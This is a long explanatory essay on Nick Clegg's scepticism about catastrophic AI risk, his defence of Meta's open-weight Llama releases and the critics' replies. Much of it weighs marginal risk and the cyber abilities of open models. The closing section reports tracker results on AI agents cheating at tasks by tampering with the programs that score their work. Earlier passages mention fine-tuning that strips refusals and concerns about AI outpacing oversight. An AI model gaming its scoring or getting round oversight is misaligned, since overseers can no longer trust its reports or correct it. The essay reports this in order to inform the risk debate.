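# Criticisms of Nick Clegg's dismissal of AI risk, and his replies

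## What did Nick Clegg say about AI risk, and when?

Nick Clegg is a British former politician who ran global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and became a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). From July 2023 he argued in public that talk of AI threatening humanity went beyond what the technology could do, and he defended Meta's decision to give away its AI models. He has remained sceptical about catastrophic risk since leaving the company, but his position on regulation has shifted. In 2026 he said that AI companies could not go on policing themselves.

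Clegg's first remarks followed a series of public warnings. In March 2023, some 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. In May, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman joined hundreds of other experts in a short letter of warning (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). Fortune (2023) mentioned the March letter when it reported Clegg's comments in July.

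### Career and roles

Clegg led the Liberal Democrats, a centrist British party, from 2007 to 2015. He was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, in a coalition government under the Conservative David Cameron, and lost his seat in Parliament in 2017.

Facebook hired Clegg in October 2018, renamed itself Meta in 2021 and made him president of global affairs in 2022, a job that combined setting the company's policy with arguing for it in public. LSE's *How to save the internet*, a notice for his talk at the London School of Economics, describes the holder of that post as the company's "chief policy decision-maker" and its main contact with governments. Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, calls him Facebook's most senior lobbyist.

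Clegg left Meta in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump's second term began; The News International's *Silicon Valley's political turn* (2026) gives the month as March. He later became a general partner at Hiro Capital, an investment firm. He also sits on the board of Nscale, a British company that builds computing infrastructure for AI, according to City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*. So he spoke about AI as a Meta executive until early 2025, and by 2026 as an investor and company director with his own interests in technology.

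### Basic terms

Most of what Clegg said about AI concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company builds one by training it on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the correct continuation more likely. The largest version of Llama 2, the Meta model that Clegg defended in 2023, has about 70 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it.

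A company can keep the weights on its own servers and run the model there, answering questions that users type into a website or app. Software developers usually pay to use the model through an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. The company can then watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. If it finds a fault, it can correct the model for everyone at once or withdraw it.

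When a company publishes a model's weights, each person who downloads them has a complete copy and can run it on any hardware they choose, with no further contact with the company. They can also train the copy on their own examples, which may make it better at a particular task but may also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The company cannot recall the copies, and fixing a fault in a later version does not fix it in the old ones.

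Clegg described the difference himself in Chatham House's *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, the transcript of his conversation with the think tank's director, Bronwen Maddox. He said that most companies that build large language models charge for API access, whereas Meta let anyone use its Llama models for free and received none of the users' data. He thought this was a great advantage for governments that wanted AI for sensitive work in health, intelligence or defence. By his count, people had downloaded versions of Llama around 350 million times.

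Clegg and Meta usually called these releases "open source". The more exact term is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the model's weights. Programmers ordinarily call software open source only if anyone may use, study, change and share it for any purpose, and can get the materials needed to do so. Meta attached licence conditions to Llama and did not release the training data.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and few companies can afford to build one. Clegg told Chatham House that Meta was spending around $40 billion that year on new data capacity for AI, though he said he might need to check the figure. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is well beyond any model he was defending. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, so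 it includes some outcomes in which people survive.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use. The next morning Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release on BBC Radio 4's *Today*. The Irish Times ran a news agency account of the interview, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*. Clegg said that many warnings of existential risk concerned models that did not yet exist, and that the models Meta was releasing, which he called "quite stupid" in many ways, fell far short of them. He also dismissed a warning from Wendy Hall, co-chair of a government review of AI, about the release.

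Clegg said in the same interview that Meta had 350 people stress-test its models for several months. Stress-testing, also called red-teaming, means trying to make a model behave harmfully before release so that its makers can fix the problems. He also called Llama 2 safer than any other large language model then available on the internet. This was Meta's own assessment, made one day after the release, when outsiders had barely had time to make theirs.

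**November 2023.** Clegg spoke at an event in London shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, which he was to attend for Meta. He compared the alarm about AI to earlier moral panics and warned against premature regulation. He described a "Dutch auction" of risks, in which detractors tried to outdo one another with outlandish theories of how AI might go wrong. Hogg reported the remarks on 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety standards, and counted Clegg among a minority of technology executives who backed AI without reservation.

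Clegg spoke at Chatham House in London in 2024, apparently in September, while he was still at Meta. The transcript is undated, but he refers in it to the British and French elections of that summer. Much of the conversation was about elections and online speech. Commentators had predicted that AI would upend democracy that year, and Clegg found it striking how little systemic effect it had had so far, though he acknowledged that this could change overnight. He said that where AI did play a part, it mostly sped up problems the platforms already knew about, above all misinformation.

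At Chatham House he also argued that commentators neglected AI's defensive uses. He said that improvements in AI had by themselves cut the share of hate speech in Facebook's content by more than half over two or three years, to about two items in every 10,000. On the BBC in 2023, he had also offered AI as a remedy for hate speech. These claims concern present-day harms on social media and do not show whether a far more capable system could escape human control.

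**September 2025.** Clegg had left Meta by the time The Bodley Head published his book, *How to Save the Internet*, on 4 September. The book is mainly concerned with a political danger, the break-up of a shared global internet. LSE summarises its proposal as global cooperation to reform the big technology companies while keeping the internet open. Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, found that the book praises Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at length and rebukes the belief that the United States can beat China in technology and remain dominant. A year earlier, Clegg had told Chatham House that a single global internet no longer existed and that he expected it to splinter further.

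**15 October 2025.** On CNBC's *Squawk Box Europe*, Clegg, who had by then left Meta, called AI companies' valuations "crazy" and the chance of a market correction "pretty high". He also doubted the promise of superintelligence, arguing that language models are probabilistic, which limits them in certain ways, and that they might not do everything people suggested. Zuckerberg, his former boss, had set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence earlier that year, according to Newsio's *Chance of AI market correction is ‘pretty high’*, a repost of CNBC's report. Clegg still expected AI to have a huge effect, but more slowly than technologists predicted, and pointed out that desktop computing had taken 20 years to spread after it became feasible.

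On **24 September 2026**, Clegg appeared at HumanX, a technology conference in Amsterdam, as a general partner at Hiro Capital and made clear that he did not speak for Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, reported that he thought voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "not going to work" and that common standards should bind them all.

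On **29 October 2026**, the Press Association reported that Clegg had called technology leaders' dire warnings about AI "apocalyptic hyperbole". He said the idea that AI would turn into something like the killer robot of the *Terminator* films was "just nonsense" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*).

### What stayed constant and what moved

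Clegg doubted in 2023 that AI would cause a catastrophe, and he still doubted it in October 2026, when AI was far more capable. But his reasons varied. On the BBC in 2023, he was talking about the models of the day, so his claim could go out of date. On CNBC in 2025, he was talking about what language models, as a method, could ever do. In October 2026, he dismissed the killer-robot scenario itself, whatever system might cause it. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. For instance, a language model that outdid human experts would be evidence against the 2025 remark, but it wouldn't show that machines will turn on people.

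Clegg also remained enthusiastic about AI. In April 2026 he told Dunn he was "delighted" at the prospect of AI teaching millions of children around the world.

Clegg's position changed on who should set the rules. In 2023 he warned against regulating too early, but by September 2026 he was saying that the companies could not be left to do as they liked. At Chatham House he had said that Meta was "not just marking our own homework" on harmful posts, because it published figures and, he thought, had an accounting firm audit them. In Amsterdam he used the same phrase to criticize AI companies in general, saying that they would not get away with marking their own homework for another 10 or 20 years.

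Clegg had never opposed all legislation. He told Chatham House that when lawmakers shouted at Meta about content, he sometimes answered that they should pass a law and the company would follow it. But he did not admire the EU's existing AI Act. Constantin quotes him calling it "a dog's dinner" because the European Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers then bolted on new parts. Before entering British politics, Clegg had worked for the Commission for five years and then sat in the European Parliament for another five.

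The reasons he gave in Amsterdam were also political. He spoke of an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI in the United States, visible in cancelled data centre projects, and of a technology so expensive that it concentrates power in a few hands. Extinction was not among his reasons. He had come to support binding rules, but he still did not share the fears of the people who had asked for them in 2023.

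According to The News International, Clegg also said in a podcast reported in June 2026 that technology companies, including his former employer Meta, had adopted the politics of Trump's movement out of self-interest.

Critics have raised three main objections to this record. The first is that Clegg himself understated the risks of advanced AI on air and on stage. The second is that Meta's open releases put dangerous capabilities in more hands. This objection is aimed at Meta, or anyone who publishes the weights of a powerful model, and at Clegg as the policy's defender. Much of that dispute is about marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The third is that Clegg was not a neutral voice, since he spoke for a company whose safety practices outside assessors rated poorly. This objection is partly about Clegg's interests and partly about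 Meta's conduct. The evidence on Meta's conduct includes the AI Safety Index, a recurring report card in which outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter of March 2023, publishes the index.

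## Did Clegg understate the risks of advanced AI?

Clegg gave four main reasons for discounting talk of an AI catastrophe. He said that the warnings concerned machines nobody had built, while existing models were "quite stupid"; that language models only guess at words, though people treat them as if they were human; that earlier inventions had also caused panics; and that talk of a distant apocalypse frightened the public and drew attention away from the benefits. His description of AI as weak was fair in 2023 but is badly out of date now. Events have not settled the separate question of whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

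### The "quite stupid" argument

In his BBC interview, Clegg took the warnings to be about an AI that "develops an autonomy and agency on its own", thinks for itself and reproduces itself, according to the Irish Times. He said that Meta's models fell far short of that and had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ‘quite stupid’*.

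This was a reasonable description of Llama 2, which replied to prompts, often got facts wrong and could not carry out a long piece of work by itself. But the warnings were largely about where the technology was going. According to Taylor, the people who signed the March 2023 letter pointed to the possibility that AI systems were already on a path to superintelligence. They could agree with Clegg about every weakness of Llama 2 and still be worried. Clegg pointed out that the dangerous models did not exist yet, but to answer their concern he needed a reason to think that progress would stall, or that people would have time to deal with the danger once it was closer.

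Still, there is a case for waiting, because it is hard to write good rules for a machine that nobody has seen. Clegg could cite the EU's AI Act, whose drafting, Constantin reports, he likened to "building a plane while it's flying". How far this justifies delay depends on how much time passes between the first signs of a dangerous ability and serious harm. If that gap is short, rules written only after the machine exists will come too late.

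### What AI could do by late 2026

The main change since 2023 is the spread of agents, which are language models connected to software tools. The model writes a command, another program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, to move a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

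The change is just as large in mathematics. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody could sensibly call such a system "quite stupid", although it may still fail at things people find easy.

Autonomy is harder to judge, and Clegg's list from 2023 is a useful test. Agents do act for long stretches without a person choosing each step, and in incidents in 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached external computer systems. On AI that reproduces itself, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026. It said that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement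 "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But it has not arrived, and Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

In the same letter, the institute addressed whether people could control such a system. It wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable models. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but called itself "highly uncertain" about this. So a government body with access to technical expertise now sees a real possibility that AI will outpace human oversight, a problem Clegg had associated with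 machines that did not exist.

Some critics still dismiss AI risk on the grounds that dangerous AI doesn't exist. On 3 December 2026, three days after Burnham described the letter to a parliamentary committee, spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026) mocked him for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn’t exist". Burnham and the institute would presumably agree that it doesn't, but they worry about what companies will build next.

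### Guessing machines

At Chatham House, Clegg called language models "guessing machines" that take in vast amounts of data and predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. He said this was why they hallucinate, or give false answers with confidence, and that the technology was "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think it is". On the BBC, he had compared the models to "vast textual databases" and to giant auto-fill tools.

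The auto-fill comparison is accurate but incomplete. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The database comparison is misleading because a model runs without its training text and mostly stores patterns learned from it.

But how a system produces its answers does not determine how good they can be. To predict the next line of a correct proof, a model has to get the mathematics right somehow. Developers also train models further by rewarding answers that pass a test, so the most likely next words are increasingly the ones that solve the problem. When a computer can check the results, a model can guess wrong many times and keep the answer that works.

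Clegg's other complaint was that people attribute human traits to AI. He told Chatham House that people credit it with all-knowing, "slightly demonic" powers, which frustrated him because "they're machines, they're not people". This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a computer to hate us, but it doesn't answer the usual argument about loss of control, which requires only a system that is good at getting things done, pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and is hard to stop. Bronwen Maddox, who was interviewing him, accepted that AI was not human but said members of the online audience were asking whether it amplified some of people's worst characteristics.

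In the same answer, Clegg cited experiments that academics ran on Facebook during the 2020 American election, with what he recalled as 150,000 to 200,000 volunteers in each group. One group saw no viral posts, and another saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm. By his account, neither change made much difference to people's political behavior. He concluded that people exaggerate technology's power over voters. That may well be right, but the experiments tested changes to a social media feed during one campaign, so they provide little evidence about software that can carry out tasks on its own.

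### Moral panics and late forecasts

In November 2023 Clegg said he remembered a moral panic about video games in the 1980s, and listed others about radio, the bicycle and the internet. Hogg reports that Clegg also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that there would be no truck drivers left by 2023, and said the United States instead had a shortage of them.

The comparison works only if AI is like bicycles and video games. Someone else could list asbestos, leaded petrol and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, where the warnings were right. Nuclear weapons have not ended civilisation, but governments have put great effort into preventing that. Any such list is also biased, because if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to list it.

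Other writers have since made the same case. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, describes the alarm as a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism" and notes that the history of technology is full of apocalyptic warnings. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next one, but it can't show that the next one is false.

The forecast about truck drivers is a better example than the bicycle because it was about AI. People who had seen cars drive themselves underestimated how long it would take to replace a workforce. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues more generally, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. This is a strong reason to doubt anyone who names a year for the end of the world, but a weaker reason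 to dismiss a warning with no date, since the danger could be real even if it arrives ten years late.

### The Bletchley Park complaint

Clegg's fourth argument was that politicians should also make the public case for AI's benefits, including new antibiotics, better medical diagnosis and personalised teaching. He told Chatham House that he had complained to Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley Park summit, about its effect on an imaginary voter, Mrs Miggins of 56 Orchard Close. After two days of constant coverage of AI's terrors, he said, she was "a lot more worried than before". He also blamed the press for preferring pictures of robots with glaring red eyes.

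Clegg said that safety work was important, and he described the distant apocalypse as something "which might happen". That is a larger concession than his tone suggests. If catastrophe is possible, his objection is to how much attention it gets, and the right amount depends on how likely catastrophe is and what people can do about it. His example of Mrs Miggins is not evidence on either point. He also offered no survey showing that the summit had put people off using AI.

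Clegg's complaint has support in government. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that the British AI minister wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". By then Clegg wanted companies to give people grounds for reassurance, whereas in 2023 he had wanted ministers to reassure them. He said in Amsterdam in September 2026 that the public backlash against AI would get worse unless everyone had to meet basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability.

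### Critics, and whether they were answering Clegg

Clegg replied directly to Wendy Hall, who had compared Meta's release of Llama 2 to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". He called this "complete hyperbole". Her warning was about what people might do with a model they could download, not about whether AI might escape human control.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI and later a Nobel laureate, is the best-known scientist on the other side. He resigned from Google in 2023. That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, suggested that large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. Hinton took Ng to be calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and replied that his own resignation did not fit that theory: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Hogg quotes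 this exchange in an article about Clegg, but Hinton was answering Ng. His reply is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he is right, and it doesn't address Clegg's claims about what language models can do.

Hinton had not softened his position by 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Ball reports in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* this figure was "not unreasonable". These remarks contradict Clegg's view, but they were about the AI companies, not him.

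Some journalists have criticised Clegg by name. Hogg wrote that Clegg had supported AI largely by playing down its risks and capabilities. Dunn suggested that Clegg was "not the greatest judge of long-term consequences", citing his record on university tuition fees and nuclear power stations. Clegg opposed the power stations in 2010, partly because they would not produce energy until 2022. However, Dunn was discussing AI teaching, and a poor record on power stations is weak evidence that Clegg is wrong about superintelligence.

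### The sceptics' case in 2026

Clegg is far from alone in doubting an AI catastrophe. In his *Prospect* essay, Ball argues that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. He points out that Coxon's and Hubinger's claims were not new, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made similar ones in 2014, and that commentators mostly assumed the people who build the technology must know best. Ball thinks the right reply should address this framing rather than how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

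Clegg is right that skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. But distrusting AI developers' warnings does not show that the risk is small, and the same distrust applies equally to reassurance from Clegg, a former Meta executive. The AI Security Institute, which is outside the industry, also has doubts about safety methods.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a case that fits the evidence better than Clegg's did in 2023. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, and open-ended work. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, without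 assuming that superintelligence follows, and they want society to build its defences.

The research group Epoch AI likewise reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models fell short on real tasks from its own staff's work. AI that can settle an old conjecture but falls short on everyday research is far more capable than auto-fill but well short of superintelligence.

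### The restatements of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Clegg expressed doubt on CNBC about what "probabilistic" AI could achieve, which was a milder form of the guessing-machine argument. The Erdős result is evidence against this argument for problems whose answers people can check, but the argument is stronger for open-ended work.

Clegg's argument about the speed of adoption was stronger. Newsio reports that he mocked Silicon Valley for expecting the whole world to adopt Tuesday's invention by Thursday. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would agree with much of that. But slow adoption gives less protection against accidents inside AI companies, which use their newest models long before most offices do.

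By October 2026 Clegg was dismissing the *Terminator* scenario itself, in which a robot would "zap us all", as Lester quotes him. Elon Musk had made the same comparison in 2023, when he warned that AI might "go Terminator". The AI Security Institute's concern is less dramatic, and someone can dismiss the robot scenario without addressing it.

The claim that such an outcome is absurd is much harder to test than the claim that current models are weak. A single good proof can refute the claim that models are stupid. But suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If ten years pass safely, the first person had given that result a 90% chance and the second a 99.9% chance. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then favour the second by only about 53 to 47. The fact that nothing terrible has happened since 2023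 is therefore weak evidence for Clegg's view, though his critics cannot treat rising capability as proof that something terrible will happen.

Evidence about whether people can control more capable systems would be far more useful than years without incident. Clegg's present position is weak here because he wants common standards for testing AI, but told his Amsterdam audience that these need not include tests before release. If a model might be dangerous in the way the AI Security Institute fears, its makers need to find out before they put it to use.

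## Did Meta's open releases put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

Testing before release matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take the model back afterwards. Meta's releases put Llama in more hands, and Meta could not choose who got it. How dangerous that was depends on what Llama could do and on what else people could download at the time. Llama seems to have added little danger. But Clegg also defended open release in general, and parts of that defence are weaker for the far more capable models of 2026.

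### What a company gives up

The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses its means of detecting and stopping misuse. People can also remove the safeguards from their copies.

Suppose someone discovers, a year after release, that a model can help with serious cyberattacks. The company can warn the public and publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

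In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risks and warning of fraud, malware and harassment. Meta released Llama 2 to the public the following month. In September protesters outside its San Francisco offices accused it of "irreversible proliferation".

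Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave evidence to the House of Lords that month. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he asks for a power to recall AI systems that misbehave, just as regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. Breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons would trigger a recall. Russell was discussing language models in general, but no regulator could enforce such a recall on a model that people had already downloaded.

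Russell also said that training models to refuse dangerous questions was not very effective, and that researchers, including his own group, had bypassed it. This criticism applies to closed models too, so it narrows the difference between open and closed models, though the owner of a closed model can still notice an attack and respond to it.

### Hall's nuclear comparison

Wendy Hall compared Llama 2 to a template for a nuclear bomb and, according to the Press Association, said that nobody could regulate it. Clegg dismissed this as hyperbole.

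Clegg was right about Llama 2, which was far less dangerous than a nuclear bomb. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the Communications and Digital Committee two months later that his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the cyberattacks it dealt with. The company also found in its research that language models gave attackers only small gains in efficiency and ability.

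Hall's comparison is still useful for thinking about stronger models, though it understates the danger in one respect. Building a bomb from a template also takes uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, while running a model that can break into computer networks takes only a computer.

Clegg's other reply was that it was "not as if we're at a T-junction" where firms could decide whether models would be open, because companies were releasing them all the time. This was true. A state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, for example, had published a large model called Falcon that spring. But Meta was itself a main source of open models. Alpaca, a well-known open project from Stanford, was an altered version of the first Llama. Because Meta had helped make open release normal, it couldn't treat the practice as entirely outside its control.

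Clegg also relied on Meta's months of stress-testing. The testing was a serious effort, but its results applied only to the model as Meta released it, and anyone who downloaded Llama 2 could change it. Before publishing weights, a company also needs to know what the model can do once someone has deliberately made it more harmful.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to open release in general. Hogg reports that after OpenAI had become less open, Sutskever told The Verge that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". He was worried about how powerful AI would become, so the weakness of Llama 2 does not answer his objection. He also expected everyone to agree with him within a few years, but not everyone has. OpenAI itself released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, after he had left.

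### The comparison with open-source software

At Chatham House, Bronwen Maddox suggested to Clegg that open release was good for terrorists. He replied that encryption protocols and the technology on which the cybersecurity industry depends are open, and that the free operating system Linux had beaten Microsoft. He thought openness tends to make technology safer over time because everyone can look for flaws in it. He said Meta had let hackers attack Llama at an event in Las Vegas, so finding and patching its errors did not depend on one company, as it would with a secret system.

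Outside scrutiny does improve software. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes how Google's analysts used an AI agent to find an exploitable bug in SQLite, a widely used open-source database. The developers fixed it as soon as Google told them, before the faulty version reached users.

That kind of repair works because the people who need the update want it. Someone who runs a database, for example, will usually install a new version to keep it secure. But when the flaw is that a model will help with an attack, the person who would have to install the update may be the attacker.

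Encryption is also a poor comparison. Engineers can safely publish an encryption method because its security depends on a secret key that each user keeps. A dangerous model has no such key, and the published file itself does the harm.

Outsiders also learn less from weights than from source code, because nobody can read 70 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code. Meta withheld the training data too. Meyer notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI that Llama did not meet, partly because the training data was missing.

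Outsiders don't always need the weights to find faults, either. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which people try to make models, including closed ones, misbehave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 of these competitions since September 2024, covering 147 models. Some research does require the weights, though, and AISI says this is true of some of its own safety work.

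### Sovereignty and the concentration of power

Clegg made a stronger argument about the concentration of power. He told Chatham House that only a handful of companies could afford to build the underlying models, and that sharing them had to be better than letting a few firms in California own the "plumbing" of the online world. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he called this concentration his biggest concern about AI. He said that without open models the technology would end up in the "clammy hands" of a few private operators (transcript in Digital Watch's *Can National Security Keep Up with AI?*, 2025).

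Clegg thought Britain in particular would be "mad" not to support open release, since it was not going to produce its own foundation models as fast as its competitors. With Llama, it could adapt a model that someone else had paid for. AISI agrees that there are practical benefits, and adds that organisations can rely on an open-weight model because its maker cannot alter or withdraw it. That permanence is useful to a health service, but it might worry a police force because the maker cannot withdraw a downloaded copy from someone who misuses it.

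But a country that downloads Llama controls only the version it has. It still depends on Meta for the next one, and Meta may decide not to publish it.

Clegg (2024) also made a different case to Americans in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He argued that a global standard for open AI would probably emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that American models should therefore prevail over models "from China and elsewhere". A British ministry running Llama would control its own data and its own copy of the model, while building on a standard that Clegg hoped would serve American interests. He evidently saw no conflict, since he also wrote of the interests of America's closest allies.

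Spreading power also gives it to people who will abuse it. Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the same Davos panel that AI would make criminals more dangerous and lead tinkerers to make more consequential mistakes. He was speaking of AI generally, but open release removes one way to stop either group. Clegg's argument about power probably outweighs the small danger from a weak model, but this is much less clear for a model that could bring down a hospital network.

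*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle option of releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also finds that developers and governments have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Clegg now supports common standards too, but his willingness to forgo tests before release is hardest to defend for open weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies if a fault is found later.

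### Marginal risk

Clegg's point about the T-junction is really an argument about marginal risk: only the difference that a release makes should count against it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm publishes a model three months before another firm would have published an equally capable one. If criminals with such a model would carry out two extra serious attacks a month, the earlier release adds about six attacks over those three months. Later attacks would have happened anyway, so they do not count against the first firm.

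The answer depends heavily on what we assume about the second firm. If it is publishing only because the first one did, the first release is responsible for much more than three months. The time may also matter more than it does in the simple sum, because people use it to prepare. If defenders would otherwise have had six months to fix their systems, a release three months early halves that time.

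OpenAI reasoned in this way before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports tests of gpt-oss versions that OpenAI trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

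This is better evidence than just stating that open models already exist. But if every company applies the test separately, each can add a little to what the last one published and truthfully call its own contribution small, while the total keeps growing.

### How far open models lag behind

Closed models usually gain new abilities first, and open models catch up later. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models in capability but far behind on safety.

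AISI reached a similar result for cybersecurity in July. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulation had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could get through a well-protected real network.

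These figures measure how long open models take to match closed ones, so they are only a rough guide to the marginal risk of an open release, which depends on how long it would be until the next comparable open model. If a leading company had openly released its best model that July, and the delay had stayed the same, those hacking abilities would have become openly available about four to seven months early. A new open model from Meta that was no better than GLM-5.2 would have added little, at least for people who could use GLM-5.2 instead.

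The delay may not stay the same. AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, and that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If they do, defenders have only a short time to prepare.

China's lead in open models supports part of Clegg's case. He wrote in 2024 that China was racing to develop open models, and two years later CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that China had embraced them. An American company that keeps its weights private today does not stop the world from having capable open models, though it does delay the most capable ones.

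### Who has used Llama

Clegg announced in November 2024 that Meta was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers linked to the military had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and helping with operational decisions. Llama's licence prohibited military use. Meta could make an exception for American agencies, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban against anyone else.

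Clegg's post did not mention ChatBIT, but Meta responded that the "alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of Llama was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and releasing open models of its own. Meyer, who quotes the statement, also doubted that the episode mattered much, because the researchers had used a small, year-old model and it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took the episode more seriously and called for export controls.

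Meta's reply is reasonable as a claim about marginal risk, since Chinese researchers had other models to choose from. ChatBIT is still a clear example of what critics had predicted, because a group that Meta had tried to exclude took the model and adapted it. It is also the best-known case of its kind, which is little evidence of widespread misuse given some 350 million downloads. But Meta cannot see what people do with their copies, so a short list of known misuses is weak evidence that there were few.

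### Do open models behave worse?

Open models did not come out worst on all 17 tests in Gray Swan's new safety tracker. Some press coverage in December 2026, including the headline of Whitehead (2026), *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, suggested that they had come out worst in the comparison.

One test measures how often an agent cheats at an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model. But two closed models cheated more often than any of the open ones, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A developer's care seems to matter at least as much here as whether it publishes the weights.

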